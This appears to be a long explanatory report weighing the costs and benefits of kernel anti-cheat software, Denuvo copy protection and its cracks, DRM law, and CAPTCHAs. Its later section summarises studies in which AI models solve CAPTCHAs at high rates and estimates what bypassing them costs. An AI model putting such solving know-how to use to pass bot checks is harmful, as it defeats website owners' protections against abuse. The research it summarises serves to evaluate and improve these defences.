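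Anti-cheat software can also make a computer less secure. FACEIT told players to turn off memory integrity, a Windows feature that protects the kernel, so that its software could monitor the system better. Vanguard's developer can disable or uninstall it remotely if someone finds a severe flaw, but Dorner and Klausner warn that attackers who hijacked this function would gain access to the kernel.

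Crashes are another risk. When an ordinary program fails, usually only that program stops, but a fault in the kernel can crash the whole computer. In 2026, EA traced a rise in game crashes to a conflict between its anti-cheat software, a preview version of Windows and the built-in code of some processors. EA worked with Microsoft and Intel on a fix.

Strict rules also produce false positives, where a safeguard wrongly blocks legitimate use. EA said its rule on security chips would affect 1.24% of active accounts, most of which it linked to cheating or faked hardware details. But EA (2026) also acknowledged that some belonged to legitimate players who needed an update from their motherboard's maker. Among a million players, the rule would affect 12,400. Even if nine in ten of those were cheating, it would lock out 1,240 honest players until they fixed their computers.

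EA also blocks some programs that change what a button or key does, although it knows some players may use them because of a disability. It still allows several controllers designed for disabled players. FACEIT banned people for running its software on a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one). Dorner and Klausner thought these bans could be unreasonable.

People who use Linux may not be able to play at all. Valve began selling the Steam Machine, a Linux gaming computer, in June 2026. It can't run Battlefield, Valorant or Call of Duty because of their kernel-level anti-cheat (Homola, 2026, *Anti-cheat je nejlepší zeď, jakou kdy někdo kolem Windows postavil*). Publishers lose few customers this way, since about 97% of people on Valve's Steam store used Windows in September 2023, but they may lose more if the Steam Machine sells well.

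### Developers who dropped it or did without

In May 2020, id Software added Denuvo Anti-Cheat to its shooter Doom Eternal. The anti-cheat software is separate from Denuvo's copy protection (PC Gamer, *Doom Eternal will ditch Denuvo Anti-Cheat in its next update*). It used a kernel driver to protect the game's multiplayer mode, but people who played only the solo campaign had to install it too.

Angry players flooded Steam with bad reviews of *Doom Eternal*. On 20 May, within a week of adding Denuvo's anti-cheat software, id announced that the game's next update would remove it, according to DSOGaming (2020). According to Destructoid's *Doom Eternal removing Denuvo after swift backlash from fans*, executive producer Marty Stratton said that if anti-cheat returned, the studio must at least consider letting campaign-only players go without it.

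Players had also blamed the software for making the game run badly. A week after the announcement, Stratton said the real causes were changes to how the game handled graphics memory and bugs in its character costumes, according to TechPowerUp's *id Software Clarifies Denuvo Technology Wasn't Responsible For Doom Eternal Issues* (2020). So the developer gave up the safeguard partly because of problems the software hadn't caused. The stronger complaint was that solo players had nothing to gain from it. The software was in the game too briefly for anyone to learn whether it kept cheaters out.

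When Collins and colleagues tested Counter-Strike 2, Valve's own anti-cheat for the game ran outside the kernel, and cheats worked 86% of the time. Players who want stronger protection can join FACEIT's ranked matches, which require more intrusive software. This lets players choose how much intrusion to accept for a fairer match, but those who stay with Valve's weaker system may face more cheaters.

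EA is considering something similar and may require two further Windows security features only in ranked matches, in official tournaments or from players who behave suspiciously. Valorant's developer, Riot, has loosened its rules differently, by no longer requiring Vanguard to start with the computer on Windows 11 machines that pass six security checks, according to Windows Forum's *Windows 11 Anti-Cheat Compared* (2026).

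### Catching cheaters from the server

A developer can avoid most of these harms by looking for cheating on its own servers, where players can't tamper with the software. For example, the server can work out what happens in the game and send each player only what they need to know. A cheat can't show an opponent behind a wall if the opponent's position never reached the cheater's computer. But this adds to the server's work, which can slow down a fast game.

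The other method is to look for suspicious behaviour, such as aim that is too quick or precise for a human. One system in Alangari and Alharbi's review analysed mouse and keyboard input in an older version of Counter-Strike and detected automatic aiming with 98.9% accuracy. Another did even better in Minecraft, but its developers trained it on data from only 13 people.

An accurate detection system can still produce many false accusations, because most players are honest. Suppose one player in 200 cheats, and a system catches 99% of cheaters but wrongly flags 1% of honest players. Among 100,000 players, it would flag 495 cheaters and 995 honest players, so about two-thirds of bans based on the flags alone would be wrong.

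Anti-cheat software detects cheating more accurately when it watches for longer. In a study of Mario Kart Wii, a combined score for catching cheaters and avoiding false accusations rose from 0.77 for single frames to 0.91 for whole races, where 1 is perfect. But cheaters keep playing while the software collects the extra data.

Cheat makers can also adapt to this kind of detection. Many aiming cheats already imitate human movement, and Collins and colleagues expect sellers to keep adjusting their products to whatever the servers check for. A player who sees through walls but only occasionally acts on it may look no different from one with good instincts.

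A 2020 master's thesis by Samuli Lehtonen, which Alangari and Alharbi use for comparison, rates the main anti-cheat methods from 1 to 4. Server-side statistical detection and kernel drivers both score 3 for resisting tampering. Statistical detection scores 4 for not intruding on players' computers, against 2 for kernel drivers, but it scores lower for ease of development and for the range of games it suits. These are one author's judgements, but they help explain why few developers of competitive shooters rely on servers alone. EA relied almost entirely on servers in Battlefield 1, then put kernel-level software on players' computers for Battlefield 2042.

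## How long must copy protection hold, and what happened when it was dropped?

Unlike anti-cheat software, copy protection is useful mainly until the first crack. Its value depends on how much a game earns before then and how much of that money piracy would have taken.

In *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*, published online in 2024, University of North Carolina economist William Volckmann estimated that a game loses about 20% of its total revenue if a crack appears in the first week. The loss is about 5% if the crack takes six weeks and close to zero if it takes 12, according to WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024).

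### How Volckmann measured the loss

Volckmann studied 86 games that came out on Steam with Denuvo, the earliest in September 2014 and the latest by the end of 2022. Publishers rarely release sales figures, so he needed a substitute. KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* explains that he combined the number of new Steam user reviews with the average number of active players, using player counts only for single-player games. Steam accepts reviews only from accounts that have the game, so pirated copies don't inflate the review count.

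Piracy's effect on sales is harder to measure because sales of most games fall steeply after launch whether or not anyone cracks them. A simple before-and-after comparison would blame piracy for this ordinary decline. Volckmann got around the problem by using the seemingly random timing of cracks. Some games lost their protection almost at once and others kept it for months, and he found nothing about the games that explained the difference. More expensive or better-reviewed games weren't cracked faster, as heise's *Games* reports, and TechSpot adds that genre and popularity made no difference either. If the timing is effectively random, cracked and uncracked games of the same age should differ on average only in the crack, so the gap in their sales measures its effect.

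KitGuru gives the loss as about 19% of revenue in each week after the crack. The total loss is then roughly

L = d × S

where d is the weekly loss and S is the share of the game's revenue still to come when the crack appears. A crack at launch affects nearly all the revenue, so the total loss is about 19%, close to the headline figure. A loss of 5% at six weeks implies that about a quarter of the revenue was still to come, since 0.05 divided by 0.19 is 0.26. By week 12 there is too little left for a crack to matter much. This is a simplification, but it explains where the 12-week limit comes from. Piracy doesn't become harmless after three months. Most games have just finished selling by then.

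News reports disagree about another figure, 15%. heise writes that games with a crack earned 15% less on average over the first 12 weeks, with a median of 20%, while TechSpot writes that Denuvo protected 15% of total revenue across the whole sample. The first would measure the damage from a crack and the second the benefit of the protection. The 20% figure for an early crack is better supported, because Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* quotes it directly from the paper.

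### Weak points in the estimate

Reviews and player counts follow sales only loosely. A review counts the same whether the buyer paid $70 at launch or $15 a year later. People who would pirate a game if they could may also be less likely to review it. If so, the method would miss some of the sales lost to piracy.

The assumption about timing is more important. Volckmann found that a crack's timing was unpredictable among games that cracking groups chose to target. He could have missed a weak pattern, because he had only 86 games, or a pattern involving something he couldn't measure. For example, if crackers raced to break the most hyped games, and sales of those games fell faster after launch anyway, he would have attributed some of that fall to piracy. According to KitGuru, Denuvo usually survived the first 12 weeks, so the estimate for a very early crack must be based on a minority of the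 games.

All 86 games had Denuvo, so the study can't show how many people refused to buy a game because of it. There are signs that some do. A Rotterdam School of Management (RSM) study suggested that players rate games with Denuvo worse than games without it, according to RSM's *Studie*. Some of those low ratings may be protests by people who bought the game anyway, but a publisher deciding whether to use Denuvo should subtract any lost customers, as well as the fee, from the 20%.

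### Why three months is long enough

Suppose a game would earn $50 million without piracy. By Volckmann's figures, a crack in the first week costs $10 million and one at six weeks costs $2.5 million, so protection that lasts six weeks saves $7.5 million. Another six weeks saves at most $2.5 million more. After that, protection saves almost nothing, although the publisher may still be paying for Denuvo and players are still complaining about it.

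Volckmann concludes that there is "little justification to employ Denuvo long-term", meaning for more than three months. He reasons that removing the protection affects sales in much the same way as a crack, because it gives pirates an unprotected copy. If a crack after 12 weeks barely reduces sales, removing the protection then should barely reduce them either, and it may attract buyers who had stayed away.

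Some games have more sales than average to lose after week 12, such as those that sell steadily for years or have a large expansion coming. That is a better reason to keep the protection longer than the concern that pirates will know how long to wait if the removal date is fixed. Someone happy to wait three months for a free copy could usually wait for a discount too, and was probably never going to pay full price.

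Publishers remove Denuvo at widely different times. TechSpot's *007 First Light drops Denuvo from Steam version* (2026) reports that IO Interactive dropped it from 007 First Light after two months without explaining why. Denuvo's lawsuit lists the game, so voices38 may already have cracked it by then. Square Enix comes closest to a schedule. Multiplayer.it's *Dragon Quest 7 Reimagined ha rimosso Denuvo, sei mesi dopo il lancio* reports that the company removed Denuvo from Dragon Quest 7 Reimagined about six months after launch. InternetUA's *Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026) reports that it often does so at that point to save on licence fees.

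Other publishers keep Denuvo much longer. An October 2026 update shrank the main program of Borderlands 4, then just over a year old, by about 172 megabytes. In *Borderlands 4 Appears to Have Quietly Dropped Denuvo*, Schroth (2026) took this as a sign that the protection had gone, although the developer hadn't announced it. Capcom removed Denuvo from Dragon's Dogma 2 after well over two years, shortly before an expansion, according to Kicevski (2026) in *Dragon's Dogma 2 Removes Denuvo Before October's Dark Arisen Expansion*. If Volckmann is right about the average game, most publishers keep paying for Denuvo long after it has stopped earning them anything.

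### When the crack arrives on release day

All the games Volckmann studied came out before 2023, when Denuvo usually held for months. But the general bypass that appeared at the end of 2025, known to gamers as the hypervisor bypass, gave pirates a copy of Resident Evil Requiem within hours of its release, according to TweakTown's *Hypervisor-based bypasses defeat Denuvo with day-zero cracks*. Such bypasses had typically taken a day or two, DSOGaming notes, but some now appear before the game's release. Pirates had Capcom's Pragmata two days early, Outlook Respawn reports.

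Conventional cracks, which don't require users to weaken Windows security, still take longer. The cracker voices38 needed about a month to crack Pragmata. Most older games have been cracked too. In early September 2026, crackers broke six in about a day, including Mortal Kombat 1 from 2023. A second cracker, 0xZeOn, broke one of the six. Even before that, pirates had cracked or bypassed every released game on their community's list of Denuvo titles, according to TheGamer's *There Are No More Remaining Uncracked Denuvo Games*.

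Denuvo's parent company, Irdeto, said it was working on stronger protection. *Denuvo cracked* (Fontana, 2026) reported that, at the end of April, Irdeto still hadn't explained what this would be or when it would arrive.

Volckmann estimates what an early crack costs a publisher, and there is no obvious reason why that cost should have fallen. But protection saves the publisher that money only if it prevents the early crack. If everyone who wants a pirated copy can get one on the first day, the publisher loses the 20% and pays for Denuvo as well.

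Denuvo isn't quite in that position, because some pirates won't turn off their computer's security features to play a game. The table shows what this could be worth to the $50 million game, assuming that a game without protection loses as much as one cracked in its first week.

| Situation | Lost to piracy | Saved by the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Safe crack available on day one | $10 million | nothing |
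| Two-thirds of pirates accept the risky bypass, safe crack after six weeks | $7.5 million | $2.5 million |
| One-third accept the risky bypass, safe crack after six weeks | $5 million | $5 million |
| No bypass, safe crack after six weeks | $2.5 million | $7.5 million |
| Nothing works for 12 weeks | almost nothing | about $10 million |

The shares of pirates in the table are invented, and there seems to be no public measurement of the real ones. These shares matter more than anything else in the table, and a publisher could try to estimate them. Capcom evidently thinks Denuvo is still worth having at launch. The company chose it for Onimusha: Way of the Sword even though crackers had broken Capcom's two previous games, according to PlayGround.ru's *Onimusha*.

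### What copy protection has done to buyers

Denuvo's critics complain most about performance. Players who compared versions of Resident Evil Requiem found the cracked one ran more smoothly than the one on sale, according to Outlook Respawn, but these were informal tests. It is easier to show that protection can lock buyers out. *Guideline for the Production of Digital Rights Management (DRM)* (2023) describes how Denuvo required buyers to go online every few days to confirm their purchase. Some buyers of Batman: Arkham Knight couldn't play the game because they couldn't reach the authentication server.

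The worst known case involved music CDs. In 2005 Sony BMG, then one of the four major record companies, was selling discs with a protection system called XCP. The discs had to play on ordinary stereos, so the music was not encrypted, and the protection depended on a program that installed itself when someone put the disc into a Windows computer. Owners would want to delete this program, so its makers hid it with a rootkit, the technique to which Dorner and Klausner later compared anti-cheat software.

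Mark Russinovich, a Windows specialist, found the rootkit on his own computer and described it on his blog on 31 October 2005. The rootkit hid any file whose name began with certain characters, including files unrelated to Sony BMG. Within two weeks, criminals were circulating malware that used those characters to hide from security software.

Sony BMG's first tool for uninstalling XCP made matters worse by leaving behind a flaw that let any website run programs on the user's computer, as the Princeton computer scientists J. Alex Halderman and Edward Felten reported in *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode* (2006). MediaMax, a second system used on other Sony BMG discs, put files on the computer even if the owner rejected the licence agreement.

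Sony BMG recalled the XCP discs in November, after making about 4.7 million and selling about 2.1 million. It later settled a class action, cases brought by dozens of states, and a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC settlement required it to pay buyers up to $150 each for damage to their computers.

The discs could hardly have reduced piracy enough to justify the risk to buyers. People who downloaded the album illegally got plain music files, so only buyers were exposed to the rootkit. Copying was still easy on any computer that didn't run the program, and one copy was enough to supply file-sharing networks.

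### How the record companies gave up

The record companies also put locks on downloads. Songs from Apple's iTunes Store, by far the largest seller, would play on an iPod but not on competing portable players. In February 2007 Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, published an open letter, *Thoughts on Music*, asking the companies to let him sell songs without DRM. He pointed out that in 2006 they had sold fewer than 2 billion protected songs online and more than 20 billion unprotected songs on CDs.

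Jobs had his own reasons for writing, since European consumer authorities were pressing Apple to open its system to other companies' players. But his argument was sound. The lock on a download had very little marginal value, meaning it prevented very little additional harm, because about 90% of the songs the companies sold had no lock and a pirate could copy them from CD.

EMI was the first major record label to drop copy protection (DRM), and its unprotected songs reached iTunes in May 2007. The other three followed, but they initially sold their unprotected songs through Amazon, which had opened a rival store that September. By insisting on DRM, the labels had tied their customers to Apple's players and given Apple strong bargaining power over prices. Selling files that worked on any device was a way to reduce that power. In January 2009 Apple announced that all four labels would drop DRM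 on iTunes, and it also gave up its single price of 99 cents per song.

In *Giant Pink Scorpions*, the legal scholar Moshirnia later wrote that DRM and lawsuits had by all accounts failed to control music and film piracy and had arguably damaged both industries' reputations. That alone doesn't show that removing DRM was good for business. Recorded music sales kept falling after 2009, and they might have fallen either more or less if DRM had stayed.

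In *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* (2018), Laurina Zhang separated the effect of DRM from the general decline by comparing albums that had just lost DRM with albums that still had it. She could do this because the four companies had removed DRM from their catalogues at different times. For example, if EMI's digital sales rose by 15% after it removed DRM while the other companies' rose by 5%, she would estimate that the removal added 10 percentage points. Her data covered 5,864 albums by 634 artists.

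Zhang found that removing DRM increased digital sales by 10%. Albums that sold poorly gained most, about 30%, while the best-selling albums gained nothing. She argues that sharing helps people discover unfamiliar music, which matters little for an artist everybody already knows. A company's income may therefore grow by less than the 10% average suggests. If a label has one hit that sells a million copies and 100 obscure albums that sell 1,000 each, a 30% gain for the obscure albums alone raises its total sales by less than 3%.

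The companies also changed other things when they dropped DRM. EMI's unprotected songs had better sound quality and at first cost $1.29, while the protected versions stayed at 99 cents. Better sound may explain some of the extra sales, and the higher price may have limited them. Even so, it would be hard to argue from Zhang's results that removing DRM did the companies the serious harm they had feared for years.

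In *Music Downloads and the Flip Side of Digital Rights Management* (2011), Dinah Vernik, Devavrat Purohit and Preyas Desai offered a reason why removing DRM could reduce piracy. In their mathematical model, people choose between a CD, a legal download and a pirated copy. DRM restricts only the legal download, making it less useful. Without DRM, the download becomes a closer substitute for the CD, so sellers of the two compete harder and both prices fall. Some people who would have pirated the music then buy it.

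In the same model, piracy can fall because prices have fallen, so a publisher may end up with less piracy but also less profit. Vernik and her colleagues derived this result from certain assumptions and did not test whether it happens in practice.

Book publishing provides another case, though the evidence is much weaker. Tor, a science fiction and fantasy publisher owned by Macmillan, removed DRM from its e-books in the summer of 2012. Julie Crisp, the editorial director of its British arm, wrote the following April that it had seen "no discernible increase in piracy" on any of its titles. She gave no figures, and nobody compared Tor with similar publishers that kept DRM. However, a large increase would have been embarrassing and fairly easy to notice, and Tor kept selling its e-books without DRM.

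Music and games were in different positions, so these results don't necessarily contradict Volckmann's. Anyone could copy a song from a CD on the day it came out, so copy protection on downloads protected almost nothing. New games with Denuvo often went months without an unprotected version that pirates could copy. Now that a bypass is available on release day, big games are closer to the position music was in in 2007, although using the bypass still carries a risk that copying a CD never did.

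### Why films and streaming kept it

Apple removed DRM from songs in 2009 but kept it on the films and television programmes it sold. Film studios had encrypted DVDs from the beginning, so unlike the record companies, they had never sold most of their catalogue in an open format. They also sold the same film several times, first in cinemas, then on disc, then to television, and wanted to control when each version became available.

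Streaming gave companies a stronger reason to use DRM. Subscribers pay for temporary access, and without DRM, someone could join for a month, save a hundred films and cancel. Music services have the same problem, so they brought DRM back for subscriptions. Songs that a Spotify subscriber downloads for offline listening stop working after the subscription ends.

Copy protection on streamed video only has to stop ordinary subscribers from keeping what they have rented, and most of them never try. It causes them less trouble than copy protection on downloads did, because they don't expect to own the film or move it to another device. It mostly doesn't stop pirates. New programmes often reach pirate sites within hours, and Biddle and colleagues explained in 2002 why one leaked copy is enough to supply other users.

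Streaming services can't easily drop DRM because they license much of what they show from studios, whose contracts generally require it.

### The legal value of a weak lock

American law gives publishers another reason to keep locks that don't work. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids people to bypass a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, or to make or sell tools designed to bypass one. The measure has to control access "effectively", but the statute defines this so broadly that a lock can qualify even after the public has learned to open it. The California court found this when it compared CSS to a deadbolt.

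Film studios had already won this point in 2000, in *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes*. The defendants, who had published the program that unlocked DVDs, argued that CSS encryption was too weak to count as effective. The judge rejected this because the law would then protect only unbreakable measures, which wouldn't need legal protection.

Copy protection that has been broken can therefore still limit what other companies are allowed to sell. In 2009, ten years after CSS was broken, a federal judge stopped RealNetworks from selling RealDVD, a program that let people save their DVDs to a computer. RealNetworks had a licence to use CSS, and RealDVD kept the saved films encrypted, but the judge found that the company had probably violated both the licence and section 1201. The ruling kept RealDVD off the market but did little to stop pirates, because free software for copying DVDs had been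 available for years.

A publisher that sells a game without DRM can still sue under ordinary copyright law when people copy it, but it gives up the extra claim under section 1201 against those who bypass DRM or supply the tools. That claim matters a great deal to a studio that wants a say in how every DVD player works, and much less to a game publisher that only wants to prevent copying. Section 1201 also protects cheap DRM as much as expensive DRM, so it is a poor argument for paying for Denuvo in particular.

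Denuvo is now trying to use the law against a cracker known as voices38, whom it must first identify. The statute lets anyone injured by a violation sue, so Denuvo can bring a case even though the games belong to its customers. VGC reports that it wants damages and an order forbidding voices38 to bypass its software in any "past, present, or future video game".

Denuvo's legal pursuit of voices38 has so far failed. A court allowed it to demand account details from Discord, Reddit and Valve, which owns Steam. *Denuvo versus voices38* (Sobiraj, 2026) reports that Reddit refused, Discord had too little information to help, and voices38 deleted one of the Steam accounts on the day the court approved the requests. In late November Denuvo asked for an extension until 15 March to pursue internet providers and a cryptocurrency exchange. New cracks have continued to appear.

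The lawsuit may have deterred people it didn't name more than those it did. A group that had produced many of the hypervisor bypasses shut down within weeks, after a member mentioned the risk of legal action, according to TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026). The threat of a lawsuit makes producing a bypass riskier, and some crackers are evidently more willing to take that risk than others.

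Section 1201 also affects people with no interest in piracy. Every three years the US Copyright Office reviews requests for exemptions, and it has recommended them for purposes such as repairing devices and making e-books readable for blind people. These exemptions let people bypass copy protection but generally don't let anyone else sell them the tools to do it, so people who lack the technical skill may be unable to use them.

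Security researchers have also had to be careful about section 1201. Halderman found security flaws in Sony BMG's discs before Russinovich published anything, but he consulted lawyers about the law for several weeks before disclosing them, according to *Unintended Consequences*, a report by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes section 1201. During those weeks, people who had bought the CDs kept playing them on their computers.

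## Are CAPTCHAs still worth the time they take?

Unlike a cracked game, a CAPTCHA costs the attacker something every time. It costs honest visitors something too, and usually more.

### A small charge on abuse

Long before AI could solve CAPTCHAs, attackers could reliably get past them by paying people to solve them. In *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues tested eight services that sold human solutions for $1 to $20 per thousand. The typical answer came back in 14 seconds, and all but one of the services got 86–89% of answers right. The workers earned as little as 50 cents per thousand. On one site, the hundred best-paid workers averaged $106 a month at the start of December 2009 and $47 by January.

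Krebs on Security (2012), a news site about computer crime, concluded that CAPTCHAs would remain ineffective as long as people would solve them for pennies a day. Motoyama and colleagues also thought that CAPTCHAs couldn't keep automated programs out, but didn't think they should be judged by that. They saw a CAPTCHA as a small cost that makes some kinds of abuse unprofitable.

Their example was email spam. An earlier study had estimated that each message advertising drugs earned the sender about a thousandth of a cent. At $1 per thousand CAPTCHAs, opening an account costs a tenth of a cent, so the spammer has to send 100 messages to break even. If the email provider closes the account sooner, the spammer loses money. The provider can therefore leave new accounts alone at first and save its more intrusive checks for those approaching 100 messages.

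### Which abuses the charge still stops

Current prices for human solvers are hard to establish. *COGNITION* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 0.5 to 2 cents per puzzle, but takes it from older studies, two of them from 2010.

In 2025, solving CAPTCHAs with AI still cost more than hiring the cheapest human solvers. Wang and colleagues estimated that GPT-5, a leading model, cost up to 10 cents per success on easy puzzles and far more on hard ones. The price has since fallen sharply for at least one common CAPTCHA, Google's reCAPTCHA. In *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) used free AI models on an ordinary laptop to attempt 500 live reCAPTCHA sessions. They passed 92.6% and paid nothing per solve.

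The laptop isn't free, though. Successful sessions took 81 seconds on average and failed ones 282 seconds, so a computer handling one session at a time would get through about 830 a day. If it costs $1 a day to rent, a thousand passes cost about $1.20, close to the cheapest human price in 2010. A large-scale attacker would also need many internet addresses. But running several sessions at once would lower the price towards the cost of the electricity the models use, which is less than a cent per thousand passes on the researchers' figures.

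The table shows which attacks a price of about $1 per thousand solved CAPTCHAs would stop. The second column gives the attacker's gain each time a program passes the test. These amounts are invented, except the one for the email account, which is an underground asking price that Motoyama and colleagues reported.

| Abuse | Gain per test passed | Price per thousand that removes the profit | Stopped at $1 per thousand? |
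|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a concert ticket to resell | $20 | $20,000 | No |
| Opening an email account to sell | 0.8 cents | $8 | No |
| Trying a stolen password on another site (1 in 10,000 works, worth $5) | 0.05 cents | 50 cents | Yes |
| Posting spam on a little-read blog | 0.01 cents | 10 cents | Yes |

So a CAPTCHA can still protect a small blog, but a ticket seller needs something else. The result in the password row could easily change. If one stolen password in 1,000 worked, each attempt would be worth half a cent and the attack would be profitable. If solving a CAPTCHA cost only the electricity, it would stop none of the four attacks.

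### How well machines solve them

In 2010, software was a poor alternative to human solvers. The owner of one solving service told Motoyama and colleagues that automated solving was "a big waste of time". The researchers calculated that a program costing $10,000 to develop, with 30% accuracy, would have to attempt more than 65 million puzzles before it became cheaper than hiring people. Websites could change the puzzle long before that, and the developer would have to start again.

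With general-purpose AI, changing the puzzle no longer forces the attacker to pay for a new program. *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* (Teoh, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a solver that could attempt unfamiliar puzzles without any changes. It solved 60.7% of 2,600 puzzles of 26 types. In a 30-day trial on work sent to human solving services, it solved 70.6% of puzzles it had never seen before.

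Later studies report best scores anywhere from 45% to 93%. They disagree less than those figures suggest, because they counted different things as success.

One difference is the number of attempts. Wang and colleagues gave seven models a single try at each of 18 types of puzzle. The average score was 42.3%, and GPT-5 did best with about 60%. But websites usually let a visitor try again. If a model has a chance p of solving each puzzle, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

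1 − (1 − p)^k

A solver that gets 60% of puzzles right has a 94% chance of passing within three attempts. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which overstates the odds when a model keeps making the same mistake. Still, the pass rate in live tests was also much higher than the accuracy per puzzle. The free models that Sivakorn and Gottlieb used got only 58% of one kind of reCAPTCHA puzzle exactly right and 43.5% of the other, but they passed 92.6% of sessions because reCAPTCHA kept offering new puzzles and seemed to accept some imperfect answers.

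The choice of puzzle also makes a big difference. Wang and colleagues found five types that stayed hard for every model, including adding up dice, clicking icons in a given order and placing a dot at an exact spot. They recommended that websites use puzzles like these, but some of that advice was outdated within months. GPT-5 had solved the clicking puzzle only 10% of the time, while the newer GPT-5.4 solved 81.5% of a similar set in *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026). It also placed the dot correctly 88.5% of the time. The two sets used different images, so the comparison is rough.

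The best system that Zhang and colleagues tested still solved only 22.5% of the dice puzzles, compared with 83% for people. Across all 20 puzzle types, people scored 94.1% and three commercial models scored 49–69%. Training a small open-weight model on similar puzzles raised its score from 11.4% to 71.7%. An attacker targeting one website's puzzle can therefore do better with a cheap specialised model than with an expensive general one.

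Real web pages are more cluttered than most tests. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types of CAPTCHA puzzle. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90% on clean pages and 79% on pages cluttered with distractions. On harder versions of five of the types, it solved 62%.

Song and colleagues then checked how the models entered their answers, for example whether the clicks and drags looked plausible. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 88% to 24% on the eight CAPTCHA types that supported these checks, and no model scored above 45%. This is the strongest evidence that a CAPTCHA can still stop a capable AI, but a major limitation is that they wrote the checks themselves and didn't test a live vendor's system. Also, nobody had built the models to pass those checks, which a serious attacker would try to do.

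The newest results come from *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers regard existing CAPTCHA benchmarks as largely solved, so they devised 125 new puzzles that require spatial reasoning, such as moving a sofa around a corner. GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1% of them at its medium setting, and 83.2% of one set of the puzzles at its highest setting. People solved 94.1%, but the only people tested were three of the researchers.

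A website would struggle to exploit a gap of 20 percentage points. Suppose it required three correct answers in a row. Ding and colleagues measured something close to this. People solved 84.8% of the puzzles in all three versions, and GPT-6 Astra solved 58.4%. On those figures, the website would turn away about 15% of its human visitors and still admit more than half of the bots. If it instead allowed three attempts and accepted any correct answer, nearly all people and bots would get in.

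Companies that sell CAPTCHAs say the puzzles still reduce the number of attacks by slowing bots down and making each attempt more expensive. They have an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible for abuse that earns very little per attempt. However, they can count only the bots they recognise, and a bot that passes the test looks like a person. Some of the attackers who leave a customer's website may also have moved to another.

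### What the puzzles cost people

In an experiment published in 2023, 1,400 people solved 14,000 CAPTCHAs. Distorted text took them 9 to 15 seconds on average, depending on the type, and they got 50–84% right. Programs in earlier research had solved it in under a second with almost perfect accuracy. Google's picture puzzles took people 15 to 26 seconds. The new spatial puzzles are harder, and the three researchers who tried them took 33 seconds on average.

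Some people give up rather than solve a CAPTCHA. The 2023 experiment also examined this, but its participants were paid, so they may not have behaved like shoppers who can go to another website. Motoyama and colleagues noted that the effect on real customers was poorly documented, and cited only anecdotal evidence that even simple puzzles drive many away. A business can measure the effect by showing the puzzle to a random half of its visitors. A shop that makes $10 from each of its 50,000 monthly buyers would lose $10,000 a month if the puzzle drove away 2% of them.

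Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, produced the best-known estimate of the total burden in 2023. They calculated that people had spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA over 13 years, worth $6.1 billion in wages. This values each hour at about $7.45, close to the US federal minimum wage. The total time is equivalent to 100 million tests a day taking about six seconds each.

Both the number of tests and the average time are uncertain. Bots now account for over half of internet traffic, according to figures Sivakorn and Gottlieb cite. If bots took half of the tests, people spent about 410 million hours on the rest, or half that if each test took an average of three seconds. If people took all the tests and needed 15 seconds each, the total would be about 2 billion hours. The estimate could therefore be off by a factor of a few. Spread across roughly five billion internet users,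 819 million hours is about ten minutes each over 13 years, which most people would accept if the puzzles worked.

If an honest visitor's time is worth $7.45 an hour, a puzzle that takes 20 seconds costs them about 4 cents, roughly 40 times the tenth of a cent that an attacker pays. A website that shows puzzles to 10,000 honest visitors a day takes about $410 of their time, so the puzzles must prevent at least that much harm each day to be worthwhile. If the website shows them only to the 5% who look suspicious, the daily cost falls to about $21.

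Some people can't get through CAPTCHAs at all, which averages don't show. Blind people can't solve a picture puzzle, and in surveys, screen-reader users regularly rank CAPTCHAs among the web's worst obstacles. Many CAPTCHAs offer an audio version, but this doesn't help someone who is both deaf and blind. The speech is often hard for anybody to understand, and by 2017 researchers had shown that software could transcribe reCAPTCHA's audio puzzles. Puzzles that involve counting, remembering an order or rotating shapes can also shut out people with cognitive disabilities, but researchers recommend these puzzles because they are difficult for machines.

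Language can be a barrier too. Motoyama and colleagues sent CAPTCHAs that spelled out numbers in English words to six services whose workers solved ordinary CAPTCHAs for a living. At five of the services, the workers got only 38–62% right. A website that wants to admit people from everywhere can't rely on instructions in one language.

Some vendors let disabled people register for a pass that skips the puzzle. Applicants may have to give up some privacy by providing an email address and accepting a tracking cookie. Attackers can also request passes, which gives vendors a reason to make passes harder to get.

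### Judging the visitor in the background

Some services replace the puzzle with a background check. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, for example, scores each visit from 0 (highly suspicious) to 1 (very likely human), and the website decides what score to accept. Sivakorn and Gottlieb explain that Google's system checks the browser, its cookies and its browsing history, and that someone signed in to a long-standing Google account may never see a puzzle.

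Scoring visitors saves most people time, but the company has to observe them to produce the score. Visitors who clear their cookies, browse privately or use a shared connection give the company less data and are more likely to look suspicious. People who protect their privacy in these ways therefore get more puzzles or are refused access. A refusal may also be harder to contest than a wrong answer to a puzzle, because the visitor doesn't know what caused it.

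Websites often keep a puzzle as a fallback for visitors whose score is too low. Sivakorn and Gottlieb call this fallback the weakest link, because a bot with a poor reputation can solve the puzzle. They started their own tests with no browsing history or Google account and still passed most of the time. If a low score always leads to a solvable puzzle, the scoring mainly spares honest visitors the puzzle and doesn't keep determined bots out.

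A phone check is a stronger fallback. Google had begun asking for one when someone opened several accounts from the same internet address. Motoyama and colleagues heard that underground sellers, who had typically asked $8 per thousand Gmail accounts, then had few to offer at any price. This evidence is anecdotal, but the effect makes sense because a phone number costs far more than a solved puzzle. However, a phone check identifies the user and excludes people who have no phone of their own or can't safely give out their number.

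### Letting a device vouch for its owner

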